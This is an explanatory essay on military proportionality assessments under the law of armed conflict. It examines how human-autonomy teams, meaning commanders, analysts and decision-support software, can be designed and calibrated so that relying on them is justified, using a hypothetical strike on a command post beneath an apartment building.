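# Trustworthy human-autonomy teaming in military proportionality assessments

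## What is a proportionality assessment, and where do machines enter it?

A proportionality assessment is the judgement that an attacker must make, before and during an attack, about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires it whenever an attack on a lawful target may harm civilians. Commanders have long made this judgement with the help of staff, maps and legal advisers. Many armed forces now also use software that finds targets, estimates the harm and sometimes recommends what to strike, so people and machines contribute to the judgement together. Their joint work is trustworthy if there are good grounds to rely on it, which is hard to assess without knowing what the law requires and where the software is used.

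### The rule and its neighbours

States wrote the proportionality rule down in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to kill or injure civilians, or damage civilian objects, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching it if they expect excessive harm, and requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The assessment therefore continues at least until the weapon is launched.

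Several states that fight often never joined the treaty. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran had signed but not ratified it, and Israel had not signed. The rule still binds these states as customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the Red Cross study of customary humanitarian law, list it as Rule 14 and find that state practice supports it both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups.

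In June 2016, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval gathered about twenty military, academic and government experts in Quebec. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports their discussion and is a good record of how practitioners read the rule. It doesn't name who said what or commit the ICRC to any of the views expressed. The experts agreed that the legal threshold is "excessive" harm. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher threshold, "clearly excessive", which matters only for deciding whether an individual committed a war crime.

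People often confuse proportionality with two related rules. The first is distinction, which allows an attacker to target only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The ICRC casebook for teachers puts this requirement before proportionality, and *Proportionality*, a legal reference page from CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, concludes that proportionality applies only to attacks on lawful targets. Bombing a school that holds only pupils is an attack on civilians, so no military gain could make it proportionate.

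Another rule closely related to proportionality is the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and give warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. NATO (2016) included a version of this last duty in its targeting doctrine, but the United States entered a reservation to it, so even close allies have not settled on the wording. A proportionate strike can still break the law if a smaller bomb would have achieved the same result, and a strike can still be excessive after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution.

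### A command post under an apartment building

In a hypothetical case, an armed group has set up a command post on the ground floor of an apartment building, with families living above. Analysts have confirmed the post. The attacker's staff propose striking it with a guided bomb this evening and expect the strike to kill 8 civilians, with a plausible range of 3 to 20. A strike late the next morning, when many residents are out, would probably kill fewer. But by then the group's command staff may have moved, and the attacker may not find them again.

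The principle of distinction is fairly easy to apply here, since a working command post is a military objective. The residents remain civilians, and harm to them counts in full even if the group chose the building for cover, because under Article 51(8) one side's use of human shields does not release the other from its obligations.

The later strike is harder to classify. Whether waiting is feasible is a question of precautions, but the delay also changes both sides of the proportionality assessment, since it lowers the harm and makes the advantage less certain. The experts in Quebec discussed a similar example, a night strike that spares civilians but catches fewer fighters. Gisel reports that they also noticed that armed forces take these steps in different orders. In the US process, staff take all feasible precautions before they assess proportionality. Some European forces assess it early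 and again at later points, including the end. Some experts thought the US order saves effort, but others worried that it could lead staff to regard an attack as proportionate merely because they have taken every precaution. A team that has worked all afternoon to bring its estimate down from 20 deaths to 8 may well feel that 8 is acceptable, even though it has established only that it could not reach a lower figure.

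### Harm, advantage and the weighing

An assessment has three parts. The attacker judges the expected civilian harm, judges the anticipated military advantage, and then weighs one against the other.

In the apartment case, expected civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and lost homes. The Quebec experts broadly agreed that every civilian life has the same weight in law, though one wanted an exception for medical personnel. They also agreed that lives outrank property, but disagreed on whether very grave property damage could ever outweigh a single life. Mental harm, displacement and what the experts called reverberating effects (later harm from, for example, damage to infrastructure that people depend on) are more contested. An estimate that counts only deaths therefore depends on a judgment about which harms to include.

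The anticipated military advantage is harder to assess, because the treaty defines neither "concrete" nor "direct" and the value of a target depends heavily on the conflict. For an attack on an enemy leader, one expert in Gisel listed the considerations: the threat the leader poses from now on (past deeds do not count), the disorder the death would cause, whether the attacker could exploit it, and how easily the enemy could find a replacement. For the command post, the advantage depends a great deal on whether the group has an operation planned for tomorrow and whether a deputy could run it from another cellar.

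The weighing comes next, and there is no formula for it. Military manuals mostly offer easy cases. An attacker may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing the next field, but may not bombard a village because of one sniper. People disagree about the cases in between. The Quebec experts considered a strike on the leader of Islamic State and two junior commanders that would also kill around 15 civilians, destroy a house and damage a nearby school. One expert saw no straight answer. Most felt that the law could operate while leaving commanders a margin of appreciation, though some had put the same scenario to different militaries and received radically different replies. Wright, who attended a course for US Army lawyers in 2007, asked a panel of three specialists whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience"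 to damage that was simply unreasonable.

The military advantage and the civilian harm are both uncertain. One proposal, which Gisel takes from a prosecution brief at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, is to weigh the size of each together with its likelihood. A modest but nearly certain gain might then be set against a much larger but improbable harm. In the apartment case, the staff would have to consider both the chance that the commanders are out this evening and the chance that the whole building collapses.

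### What the commander could know

Anyone who reviews an attack afterwards must judge it by what the attacker could have known beforehand. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this test the reasonable commander standard.

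Whether an attack is lawful depends on the harm and gain reasonably expected beforehand, not on the outcome. If the estimate of 8 deaths was sound and 20 people die, the extra 12 deaths do not by themselves make the strike unlawful. If the staff expected 60 deaths for a trivial gain and the building turned out to be empty, the attack broke the rule although it hurt nobody. The commander must also have made "reasonable use" of the available information, which a commander with a live video feed of the street has not done if nobody watched it. If a program supplied the information, it must also have been reasonable to rely on the program.

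The experts whose views Gisel collects disagreed on how objective the standard is. One held that it is inherently subjective, however honest the commander. Another replied that the law must aim at objective criteria and cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation. Several would leave some room for the commander's own view in a criminal trial but apply a more objective measure to the state or armed group as a whole. On that reading, an army that puts an untrained officer in charge of strikes can violate the rule even if the officer is not personally guilty. Another remark from the meeting, that expectations must draw on experience, matters a good deal for software. If damage assessments keep showing that strikes have different effects from those the staff predicted, the staff ought to change the predictions.

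### Estimating the harm

Of the three parts, only expected civilian harm has a well-established technical procedure, which armed forces call collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American version. Commanders must apply it when they evaluate proportionality, and the analysts who carry it out need a formal qualification and certification. The analysts use tables that give the radius within which each weapon can cause collateral damage, and others that give population density. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, helps produce the population tables.

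The method has five levels: an initial analysis, a general analysis for precision-guided munitions, an analysis of the particular weapon, a refined analysis and a casualty analysis. In outline, the analyst draws a hazard area around the aim point and looks for homes, clinics and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level and adds detail about the weapon, the fuze and the delivery method, which usually shrinks the area. In the briefing slides *Targeting*, Van Hoofstat (2017) draws the areas as rings that shrink from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4.

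At level 5 the analyst can no longer avoid the people and has to count them. A simplified form of the calculation is

expected deaths = people in the affected area × share of them whom the weapon kills.

The following inputs for the apartment case are invented. If 20 residents are at home and the bomb kills 40 per cent of them, the estimate is 8 deaths. If 12 are at home and a quarter die, it is 3. If 25 are at home and the upper floors collapse, killing four in five, it is 20. The estimates vary with who is in the building tonight and how it will fail, and a density table cannot settle either.

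The time of day can outweigh every other factor. A sample target sheet in Van Hoofstat, for a headquarters in a Libyan scenario, lists a casualty estimate of 250 by day and 12 by night, with the restriction "Night time attack only".

There is little public evidence of how accurate these estimates are, and officials have disagreed with outside analysts about whether better evidence is possible. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was not practical to produce statistics isolating how much a particular tool, such as the programs DCiDE or DIEE, reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, answered that it was both practical and necessary, given the differences between predicted and actual harm. Lewis seems right, at least on the principle, because without comparing forecasts with outcomes, nobody can know whether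 the actual number tends to be 8 or 15 when the estimate is 8.

Even a perfect estimate of incidental harm would cover only one side of the assessment, because the commander must also judge the military advantage. The commanders in the Quebec discussion understood this, and Gisel records that the procedure is a scientific and statistical aid for judging incidental harm, not a proportionality assessment. The commander receives the harm estimate as a number produced by a method, but may find the military advantage described only in a paragraph of argument from the people who want to strike.

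### Casualty thresholds

Many forces set a casualty threshold, an administrative rule that a strike needs a higher commander's approval if expected civilian casualties exceed a certain number. According to the experts in Gisel, this number had fallen in then-recent conflicts from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero, with an exception for troops under fire.

A threshold determines who can approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. One expected death can be excessive if the target has almost no military value, and a strike well above the threshold can be lawful if the military advantage is large enough. Some experts therefore thought that these orders go beyond what the law requires, since commanders must refer even obviously proportionate attacks to their superiors. A few policies were stricter still. NATO said it had planned its 2011 air campaign in Libya on a "zero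 expectation" of civilian death or injury, and described this as more than the law requires.

Opinions differed on what escalation achieves. Sceptics said it merely moves the problem, because the senior officer has no better definition of "excessive" than the junior one. Others pointed to the senior officer's experience, larger staff and distance from the fight, which makes the officer less attached to a target that a team has spent weeks tracking. Coalitions have sometimes avoided escalation by having a partner that didn't need higher approval fly the mission instead of one that did.

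A threshold also ignores how uncertain the estimate is, unless the orders specify which figure in the range to use. In the apartment case, the estimate is 8, but the plausible range runs to 20. The strike goes to a higher commander if the threshold is 5, but not if it is 10.

Some forces also use a matrix in which staff rate the harm and the advantage as low, medium or high. Low advantage with high harm counts immediately as excessive, and certain other combinations go to a higher commander. Gisel reports that numerical versions have existed for years. Many of the experts found such aids very useful, provided they support the individual commander's decision rather than replace it.

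### The targeting cycle

Proportionality assessment is part of the longer process of targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as a command function that draws on planners, intelligence staff, operators with combat experience and judge advocates (military lawyers). A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the American targeting cycle into six phases.

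In the first phase the commander sets the objectives and the end state, and planners turn them into effects to achieve. Software can run war games and compare possible courses of action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found few public details about such strategic uses. Most reported examples came from lower levels, where forces pick and strike individual targets.

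Much of that software is used in the second phase, target development. Intelligence analysts find, vet and rank candidates, and legal advisers check whether each is a lawful target. Programs can detect objects in imagery, sift communications, or predict from someone's contacts whether that person belongs to an armed group and how senior they are. In the apartment case, a program might have flagged the building because of the radio traffic coming from it. A mistake in this phase is very serious because the target is taken as given in every later step. If the "command post" is really a taxi office, there is no military advantage to weigh, and the estimate of 8 leaves out the people in the office.

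In the third phase, called capabilities analysis, weapons specialists match munitions to the target and certified analysts estimate the collateral damage. Computers have long done much of the arithmetic. Newer programs could compare many combinations of weapon, fuze and strike time, and show that the late-morning strike lowers the estimate.

The commander decides in the fourth phase, with advice from the legal adviser, and the proportionality weighing naturally belongs here. U.S. Air Force doctrine calls for special handling of "sensitive" targets, where a strike's likely effects on civilians exceed a national notification threshold. A program may rank the options or recommend one, but the commander still formally decides.

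During the fifth phase, mission planning and execution, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack takes effect. Aircrew and operations centre staff have to react if, for example, a bus stops outside the building. The experts in Gisel observed, however, that pilots today do not necessarily see what they hit, because the weapon flies to coordinates that someone programmed beforehand. Software that tracks movement around the target could partly compensate for this. In the last phase, analysts assess the damage, again with imagery tools. Their findings can help correct the next estimate if someone feeds them back.

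This sequence describes deliberate targeting, which allows enough time to put a target into a plan. In dynamic targeting, targets appear too late for the plan, so staff must go through the same steps in much less time and with less intelligence, under the same legal duty. One expert in Quebec recalled calling off more of these targets of opportunity than his side engaged. Soldiers under fire can often do little more than shoot back at the source. Faster software is most attractive when time is short, which is also when people have the least time to check what it produces.

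### Support, weapon or teammate

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. Such systems are much older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even their makers may find it hard to trace how an input led to an output.

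The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once somebody has activated it. In the apartment case, a decision-support system might find the post, produce the figure of 8 and recommend striking this evening. A commander would then approve or refuse the strike. An autonomous weapon would find the post and attack it without a commander approving a strike on this particular building.

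That line is clear in principle, but it depends on a human actually making the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the word "support" assumes a benefit that a system may not deliver, since it can also diminish the human role. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that support systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, and so could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They base this on press and other reports of Israeli practice since October 2023. If a commander approves forty recommendations an hour, the system still differs formally from an autonomous weapon, but that difference has lost much of its practical value.

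Another distinction is between a tool and a teammate. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define a human-machine team as at least one human and one machine working toward a shared goal. For them, interaction becomes teamwork when the people and the machine depend on each other's activities and results, and the machine has some agency, acting independently and taking initiative. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with the same main title, reserve the term "human-autonomy teaming" for interdependent work in which people and autonomous agents have distinct roles and the agents interact independently with other members. A human-autonomy team, then, consists of people and at least one partly autonomous system that depend on each other to reach a shared goal.

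By this measure, a program that returns a casualty estimate when an analyst enters a weapon and a set of coordinates is a tool, however sophisticated its model of blast and rubble. Suppose a system monitors the apartment building through the afternoon, detects that more families than usual have come home, reruns the estimate without a prompt, warns the commander that it has risen from 8 to 13, and proposes the late-morning strike. This system is much closer to a teammate, because the commander depends on it to detect changes and it depends on the commander for what it cannot observe, such as the group's plans for tomorrow. It has considerable autonomy in assessment but no authority to release a weapon, so a system can be a teammate without being an autonomous weapon.

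## What does trustworthiness require of a human-autonomy team?

In the apartment case, a monitoring system warns the commander that expected deaths have risen from 8 to 13. Trustworthiness concerns whether the commander would be right to believe the warning, as distinct from trust, which concerns whether the commander does believe it. Trustworthiness depends on the system, the people who supply its data and check it, and how the people and the system work together.

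### Trust and calibration

*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study of military human-machine teams for the Swiss defence department's technology centre, uses a definition of trust from research on organisations. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) defines it more narrowly as the belief that someone or something is trustworthy for a particular task in a particular context. On either definition, trust is a state of mind that can be mistaken, as when a new commander distrusts an excellent program or a tired one trusts a program that nobody has checked against a real strike.

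Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Suppose that a program produces 100 harm estimates, of which 80 are sound and 20 are too low, and that the operator accepts 95 per cent of them regardless of quality. On average, the five rejected estimates will include four sound ones and one that is too low. The other 19 low estimates will go to the commander as if they were sound.

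More suspicion in general would do little good. An operator who has learned that the program is right 80 per cent of the time might accept 80 per cent of its estimates, again regardless of quality. The operator's trust now matches the program's average reliability, but the operator catches only 4 of the 20 low estimates and rejects 16 sound ones. One in five accepted estimates is still too low, as before (19 of 95, or 16 of 80). An operator who can usually tell low estimates from sound ones might instead reject 15 of the low estimates and 5 of the sound ones. This operator would also accept 80 estimates, but only 5 of them, about 6 per cent, would be too low.

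The operator needs information about each case to tell them apart. If analysts have time to recheck 25 of the 100 estimates and pick them at random, they should find about 5 of the 20 low ones. Suppose instead that the program marks 25 estimates as doubtful, perhaps because the head count is old or the building is an unusual type, and that 15 of the low ones are among them. The analysts would then find 15 low estimates by rechecking those 25, which is the same amount of work.

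Rickli and colleagues warn that people who trust a machine too little will leave it unused and lose its benefits, while people who trust it too much will use it where it is unsuitable and give up control. For harm estimates, too much trust is usually the worse mistake, because if nobody notices that an estimate is too low, the strike kills more people than the staff weighed against the military advantage. But rejecting a sound estimate also does harm if the staff replace it with a hasty guess. Mayer (2023) adds in *Trusting machine intelligence* that the appropriate level of trust varies with the context in which people and machines work together, so a unit can't settle it permanently when it buys the software.

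Rickli and colleagues list transparency, training, experience with the system and a good interface among the things that help people calibrate their trust. Many researchers also argue that people calibrate better when they and the machine have to depend on each other, but Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues noted in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* that empirical research on this was lacking.

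Testing the program alone therefore cannot show whether a team is trustworthy. If a better program gets only 5 of 100 estimates too low and its operator accepts all 100, 5 low estimates reach the commander, as many as with the worse program and the attentive operator. The two teams perform equally well for now, but if the fighting moves from villages to a city of concrete towers and the better program starts to fail, an operator who accepts every estimate will not catch the errors.

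### Designing for trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy Human-Autonomy Teaming for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2024), Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands observes that military work on human-autonomy teams has dealt mainly with the technical side of tasks like reconnaissance and target engagement, and less with law, ethics and the effects of an attack. She equates building a system in a trustworthy way with building it safely, responsibly and reliably. She found no earlier effort to build such teams for proportionality assessment, so she set out to define the concept and propose a design framework for it.

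Her claim of a gap is narrow and plausible. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a systematic literature review on autonomous weapons, also found gaps in researchers' understanding of trust during the development and deployment of such weapons. Legal scholars had already considered software for proportionality assessments, but not how to build it. Woodcock, whose abstract appears in the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality*, concludes that systems which claim to recommend an answer on proportionality are unfit for that purpose. As far as a literature search can show, the earlier literature contained no design for a better system.

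Maathuis uses design science research, a method suited to studies that produce an artefact (a concept, model or program) to solve a practical problem. The researcher identifies the problem, derives requirements from the literature and from practice, builds the artefact, demonstrates it on a case, and evaluates it against the requirements. Maathuis and Cools (2025) later used the same steps in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* to build a simulation of a team that assesses proportionality. The method's strength depends on how the artefact is evaluated. A demonstration on an invented case can show that an artefact is coherent and usable, but not that commanders who use it make better judgements.

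She combines this with value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and others developed for computer systems. Its premise is that designers build values into technology whether they mean to or not, so they should do it deliberately and early. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work, they identify which values are at stake and whose they are. In empirical work, such as interviews and observation, they study how people rank those values and behave in practice. In technical work, they examine how a given design supports or hinders those values.

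The approach also separates direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who only live with its effects. In the apartment case, the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander are direct stakeholders, and the families upstairs are indirect ones. A design team that consulted only the users might learn that they want one clear number on the screen. Civilians who have lived through an air campaign might care far more that the screen shows 20 beside the 8. Users and civilians might also disagree about how sure the program must be before it marks a building as inhabited, because a high threshold saves the analysts work but makes the program miss more homes.

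Value sensitive design has limits when applied to weapons. Much of the work is secret, which makes it hard to consult outsiders, and the people most affected live in enemy territory. The approach also has no built-in way to distinguish moral values from mere preferences. If every officer consulted prefers speed, a method that only collects preferences will produce a design that favors speed. Targeting law partly fills this gap, because stakeholders cannot remove the duty to take civilians into account.

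### A human-centred framework

In the same year, Maathuis used both methods in *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations* to produce a framework for a neighbouring field, with proportionality as her running example. She defines human-centred AI in military cyber operations as a sub-field of AI that puts human needs, reasoning, input, control and feedback at the centre of design, development, deployment and use.

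Her example is an attack with malware. The *needs* are the military objectives. *Reasoning* covers the assessment that the malware's unintended effects would not be excessive compared with the advantage. *Input* is the data, such as the target's location and the malware's characteristics. *Control* means that designers decide from the start how autonomous the weapon will be and how people interact with it. *Feedback* lets people correct and improve the system.

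She places three layers around this core. The social layer holds the context, such as what the staff already know about civilian objects in the area and what the rules of engagement permit. The socio-technical layer holds norms, such as the principles of distinction, precaution and proportionality, and values, such as transparency and the right to life. The technical layer contains the requirements, the data, the model and the finished system.

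The framework is a useful checklist, especially because it includes feedback, which a buyer of targeting software could easily forget. In the apartment case, feedback would mean comparing the estimate of 8 with the later damage assessment and correcting the model. But the framework sets no standard for how good any element has to be. Maathuis writes that the right to life should be guaranteed and collateral damage avoided or minimised, without offering a way to measure either or to choose when a value conflicts with an objective. Proportionality assessments exist because of that conflict. Her example illustrates the categories, but nobody has yet shown that a team that fills them in makes better decisions.

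"Reasoning" raises a further difficulty. Maathuis describes it as enabling AI systems to model moral dilemmas and make choices that put human well-being first. If those choices include whether 8 deaths are excessive, this description conflicts with the view, common in the literature on human control, that only people should make such choices.

### What each part of the assessment needs

Since harm, advantage and weighing are such different tasks, it makes sense to derive the requirements for each of them separately.

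An estimate of civilian harm and its stated uncertainty must both be accurate. If a program gives ranges that should contain the actual toll nine times out of ten, they should do so in about 90 of 100 strikes. If they do so in only 60, the program is overconfident, even if its central estimates are right on average. Knowing where the uncertainty comes from also helps the staff reduce it. In the apartment case, they can reduce the uncertainty about who is at home by watching the entrance for longer, and the uncertainty about a collapse by choosing a smaller bomb, but they can't tell from the range of 3 to 20 alone which would help more.

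A program should also signal when it cannot handle a case. The subject-matter experts surveyed in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) named this among the features that matter in an AI teammate, along with a smooth handover of such cases to a human. They also wanted meaningful explanations and wanted to know how the program's makers had trained it and on what data. However, experts who say what would win their trust are not measuring trustworthiness. For example, they wanted the machine's performance to match the human's expectations and experience, and a program that repeats an analyst's own mistakes would do well by that standard.

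The main requirement for assessing military advantage is access to the commander's purpose. If the purpose is to disrupt an attack that the armed group has planned for dawn, a strike late the next morning achieves almost nothing, however many lives it spares. But if the purpose is to wear down the group's leadership over several months, a half-day delay matters little unless the leaders escape. A program given only the location of the command post can't distinguish these situations, and it may rank the two strikes by the chance of hitting somebody important. The commander therefore has to state the purpose in a form that the system can use and update it when the plan changes. The system has to show which purpose it used, or the staff may weigh this evening's expected harm against an advantage based on last week's plan.

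The weighing requires reasons, time and freedom to refuse. Woodcock treats proportionality as a practice of legal reasoning, and argues that decision-support systems reach their recommendations in a substantively different way. A program trained on past approvals might rate the evening strike as "proportionate, 0.82". That score may reflect fairly well how earlier commanders decided similar cases, but it comes with no reason why stopping these officers tonight is worth eight lives, so a legal adviser has no reasoning to challenge.

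A commander needs enough time to judge each recommendation. One who handles forty an hour has 90 seconds to consider the expected civilian harm, the military advantage and the uncertainty about both. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) compares such situations to an autonomous car that suddenly hands control to its driver in heavy traffic, where the driver has no real chance to intervene but takes the blame for a bad design.

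Operators' freedom to refuse a recommendation depends partly on rank and culture and partly on the interface. In *Meaningful human control of drones*, Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022) name information and control as the two conditions of responsibility. They define control as soldiers' ability to interpret the system's output and use their own judgement. They point out that a support system defeats its purpose if it leads operators always to follow it or always to ignore it. Designers make refusing a recommendation much harder than accepting it if acceptance takes one click and refusal requires a written justification.

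### Meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the demand for time, understanding and power over a use of force is called meaningful human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO take it to mean that people can make all the moral decisions and machines make none. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship it was launched at. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain engine sound is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is even less clear. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that they can't draw an exact line, and leave experts to judge how much room a machine has to interpret its orders.

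People can exercise control before a moral problem arises or while it is happening. At noon, with time to think and a lawyer in the room, the commander might order the system to hold the weapon if more than ten people enter the building. But nobody on the team knows yet that a family on the second floor has invited guests for the evening. An officer watching the entrance at eight o'clock can see the guests arrive but has perhaps a minute to react. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping the means to adjust them at the last moment.

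Van Diggelen and colleagues count any decision that affects human values as a moral decision, and their definition rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences its outcome. Taken literally, this would forbid decision support such as a warning that expected deaths have risen from 8 to 13, because the warning is meant to influence the commander. A more workable reading is that machines may supply and update the facts, while people decide how much harm the military advantage can justify. Even so, supplying facts can contribute to the use of force. Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that a system that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead to a later use of force.

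Control can also be excessive. Steen and colleagues exclude both the operator who follows the system without thinking and the one who has to micromanage it. Like Maathuis, they adopt the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal to treat human control and automation as two separate scales, so that a design can score high on both. An analyst who must confirm each of 200 people that a camera detects formally has plenty of control, but has no attention left to consider whether the building might collapse. If the program does the counting and shows the analyst only the six doubtful detections, both automation and the analyst's real influence on the result increase.

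One person seldom holds all this control. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that describes 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, with moral decisions throughout. In the apartment case, the engineer who chose the program's default setting and the officer who named the target both shaped the choice the commander faces in the evening.

### Dividing the work on the apartment building

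Interdependence and Trust Analysis, the framework of Centeio Jorge and colleagues, is a method for deciding who should do what in a team of humans and machines. The designer breaks the shared goal down into tasks that need no further division. Each task could be performed by the human alone, the machine alone, or both jointly. The designer asks whether each of these possible performers *can* do the task, whether it *will*, and whether external factors such as permissions and circumstances allow it. A performer that fails any of these conditions is ruled out for that task.

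The answers determine which of five arrangements are possible: human alone, machine alone, human with optional machine support, machine with optional human support, and mandatory joint work. In an example from Centeio Jorge and colleagues, a human and a machine prepare potatoes. The machine isn't allowed to hold a knife, so the human chops them without help. The human doesn't want to peel them alone but would do it with the machine. The designer still has to choose among the arrangements that the method shows are feasible.

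For the apartment building, a designer might fill in the table like this:

| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Jointly | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the residents at home | No, cannot watch every entrance for hours | No, cannot see who stayed indoors | Yes | Mandatory joint work |
| Notice changes and warn | No, too slow | Yes | Yes | Machine with human support |
| Estimate the deaths | Yes | No, the US method requires a certified analyst | Yes | Human with machine support |
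| Judge the military advantage | Yes | No, does not know the commander's plans | Yes | Human with machine support |
| Weigh harm against advantage | Yes | No, not permitted | No, not permitted | Human alone |
| Hold the weapon if a preset condition arises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machine with human support |

A machine could weigh the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage and produce an answer, but the designer has forbidden it to, in line with van Diggelen and colleagues. Although refraining from an attack is also a moral decision, the machine may hold fire because it is then only carrying out a condition that the commander set in advance.

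The question "will they?" is the most original part of the method and the part that designers of military software are most likely to skip. An analyst may be able to recheck the program's estimates but, by the thirtieth that evening, not do it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also ascribe intentions to machines, which seems a stretch for a program that estimates blast damage. For a program, one can instead ask what its makers optimised it for, because a program rewarded for finding many targets will find many.

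The machine's beliefs about its human partner, called artificial trust, matter too. They are the subject of Centeio Jorge's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*. In the apartment case, a system that recorded the analyst accepting thirty estimates in a row without checking any might send the next one to a second analyst.

The method's reliance on ticks and crosses is a weakness for this purpose. Somebody has to decide whether the program that gets 20 of 100 harm estimates too low is good enough to earn a tick, and the table doesn't show that decision. The evidence for the method is also thin. Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried an early version on four researchers in two paired interviews, and shortened it because the researchers were overwhelmed by filling it in. They then gave the new version to a focus group of two firefighters and three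 researchers, who used it to plan how a robot should search a building for people during a fire. These tests can show whether people find the table helpful for discussing a design, but not whether the resulting teams perform better.

### Can a machine be a teammate at all?

Some researchers reject the word "team" for people working with machines. A common definition of a team, which Rickli and colleagues quote, begins with "two or more people". In the preface to their study, Ladetto notes that team members usually feel solidarity with each other and asks whether anyone can expect that of a machine. The objection also applies to trust, because people trust a colleague partly for having integrity and wishing them well, and a program has neither integrity nor goodwill. Steen and colleagues assume that only people can have moral agency and moral responsibility. If that is right, a commander can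 rely on a program as one relies on a bridge, but it is a mistake to speak of trusting it. The mistake may be dangerous if it makes people defer to the program as they would to an experienced officer.

Rickli and colleagues accept much of this. They complain that military writers call almost any use of AI a team, and they reserve the word for systems that share an understanding of the situation with people, communicate with them in both directions and take over tasks as circumstances change. They place other systems on a continuum that starts with simple tools. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for detecting objects in surveillance footage, falls between a tool and a collaboration in their view because it can't go beyond its set tasks or help reassign them. A human factors expert they interviewed disagreed with this approach and thought human teams were the wrong standard for machines.

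The dispute over the word "team" matters little for proportionality assessments. The looser definition, people and a partly autonomous system that depend on each other, describes a real design problem. If an analyst and the software each need the other to count the residents, they can fail together in ways that neither would alone.

The best reply to the objection about trust is the distinction between performance trust and moral trust, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues take from the psychologists Ullman and Malle. Performance trust concerns competence and reliability. A program can deserve it for a given task within tested limits, and counting residents or recalculating an estimate requires nothing more. Moral trust concerns integrity and good will. The weighing requires it because the people endangered by the strike depend on somebody taking their lives seriously. The objection is therefore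 right about the weighing, which is another reason to leave that row of the table to the human alone, but it has much less force against relying on a well-tested estimate of who is in the building.

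## Which parts of the judgement can be handed to a machine?

The table for the apartment building leaves the weighing to the commander alone, but not everyone would draw the line there. Some lawyers worry even about programs that only supply facts, since the choice of facts can decide the outcome. By contrast, some philosophers would let a weapon attack without further approval if a commander had already judged that kind of attack.

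### Legal reasoning as a human practice

Taylor Woodcock makes the fullest case against machine recommendations in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024). She distinguishes rules from standards. Anyone with a speedometer can apply a rule such as a speed limit, but the meaning of a standard such as "excessive" depends on how commanders, legal advisers and courts argue about cases and accept or reject each other's reasons. Woodcock uses "human agency" to mean a commander's participation in that practice when judging a strike. She assumes for the sake of argument that engineers could build a program that predicts whether a strike is proportionate, but she still considers it unfit for the purpose.

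One difficulty is that the program assesses a strike by how well it fits patterns in earlier data, while a commander must decide which features of this case matter, such as whether a resident carrying boxes downstairs is taking part in the fighting. The pattern may also rest on something irrelevant. The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) gives the example of an image program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

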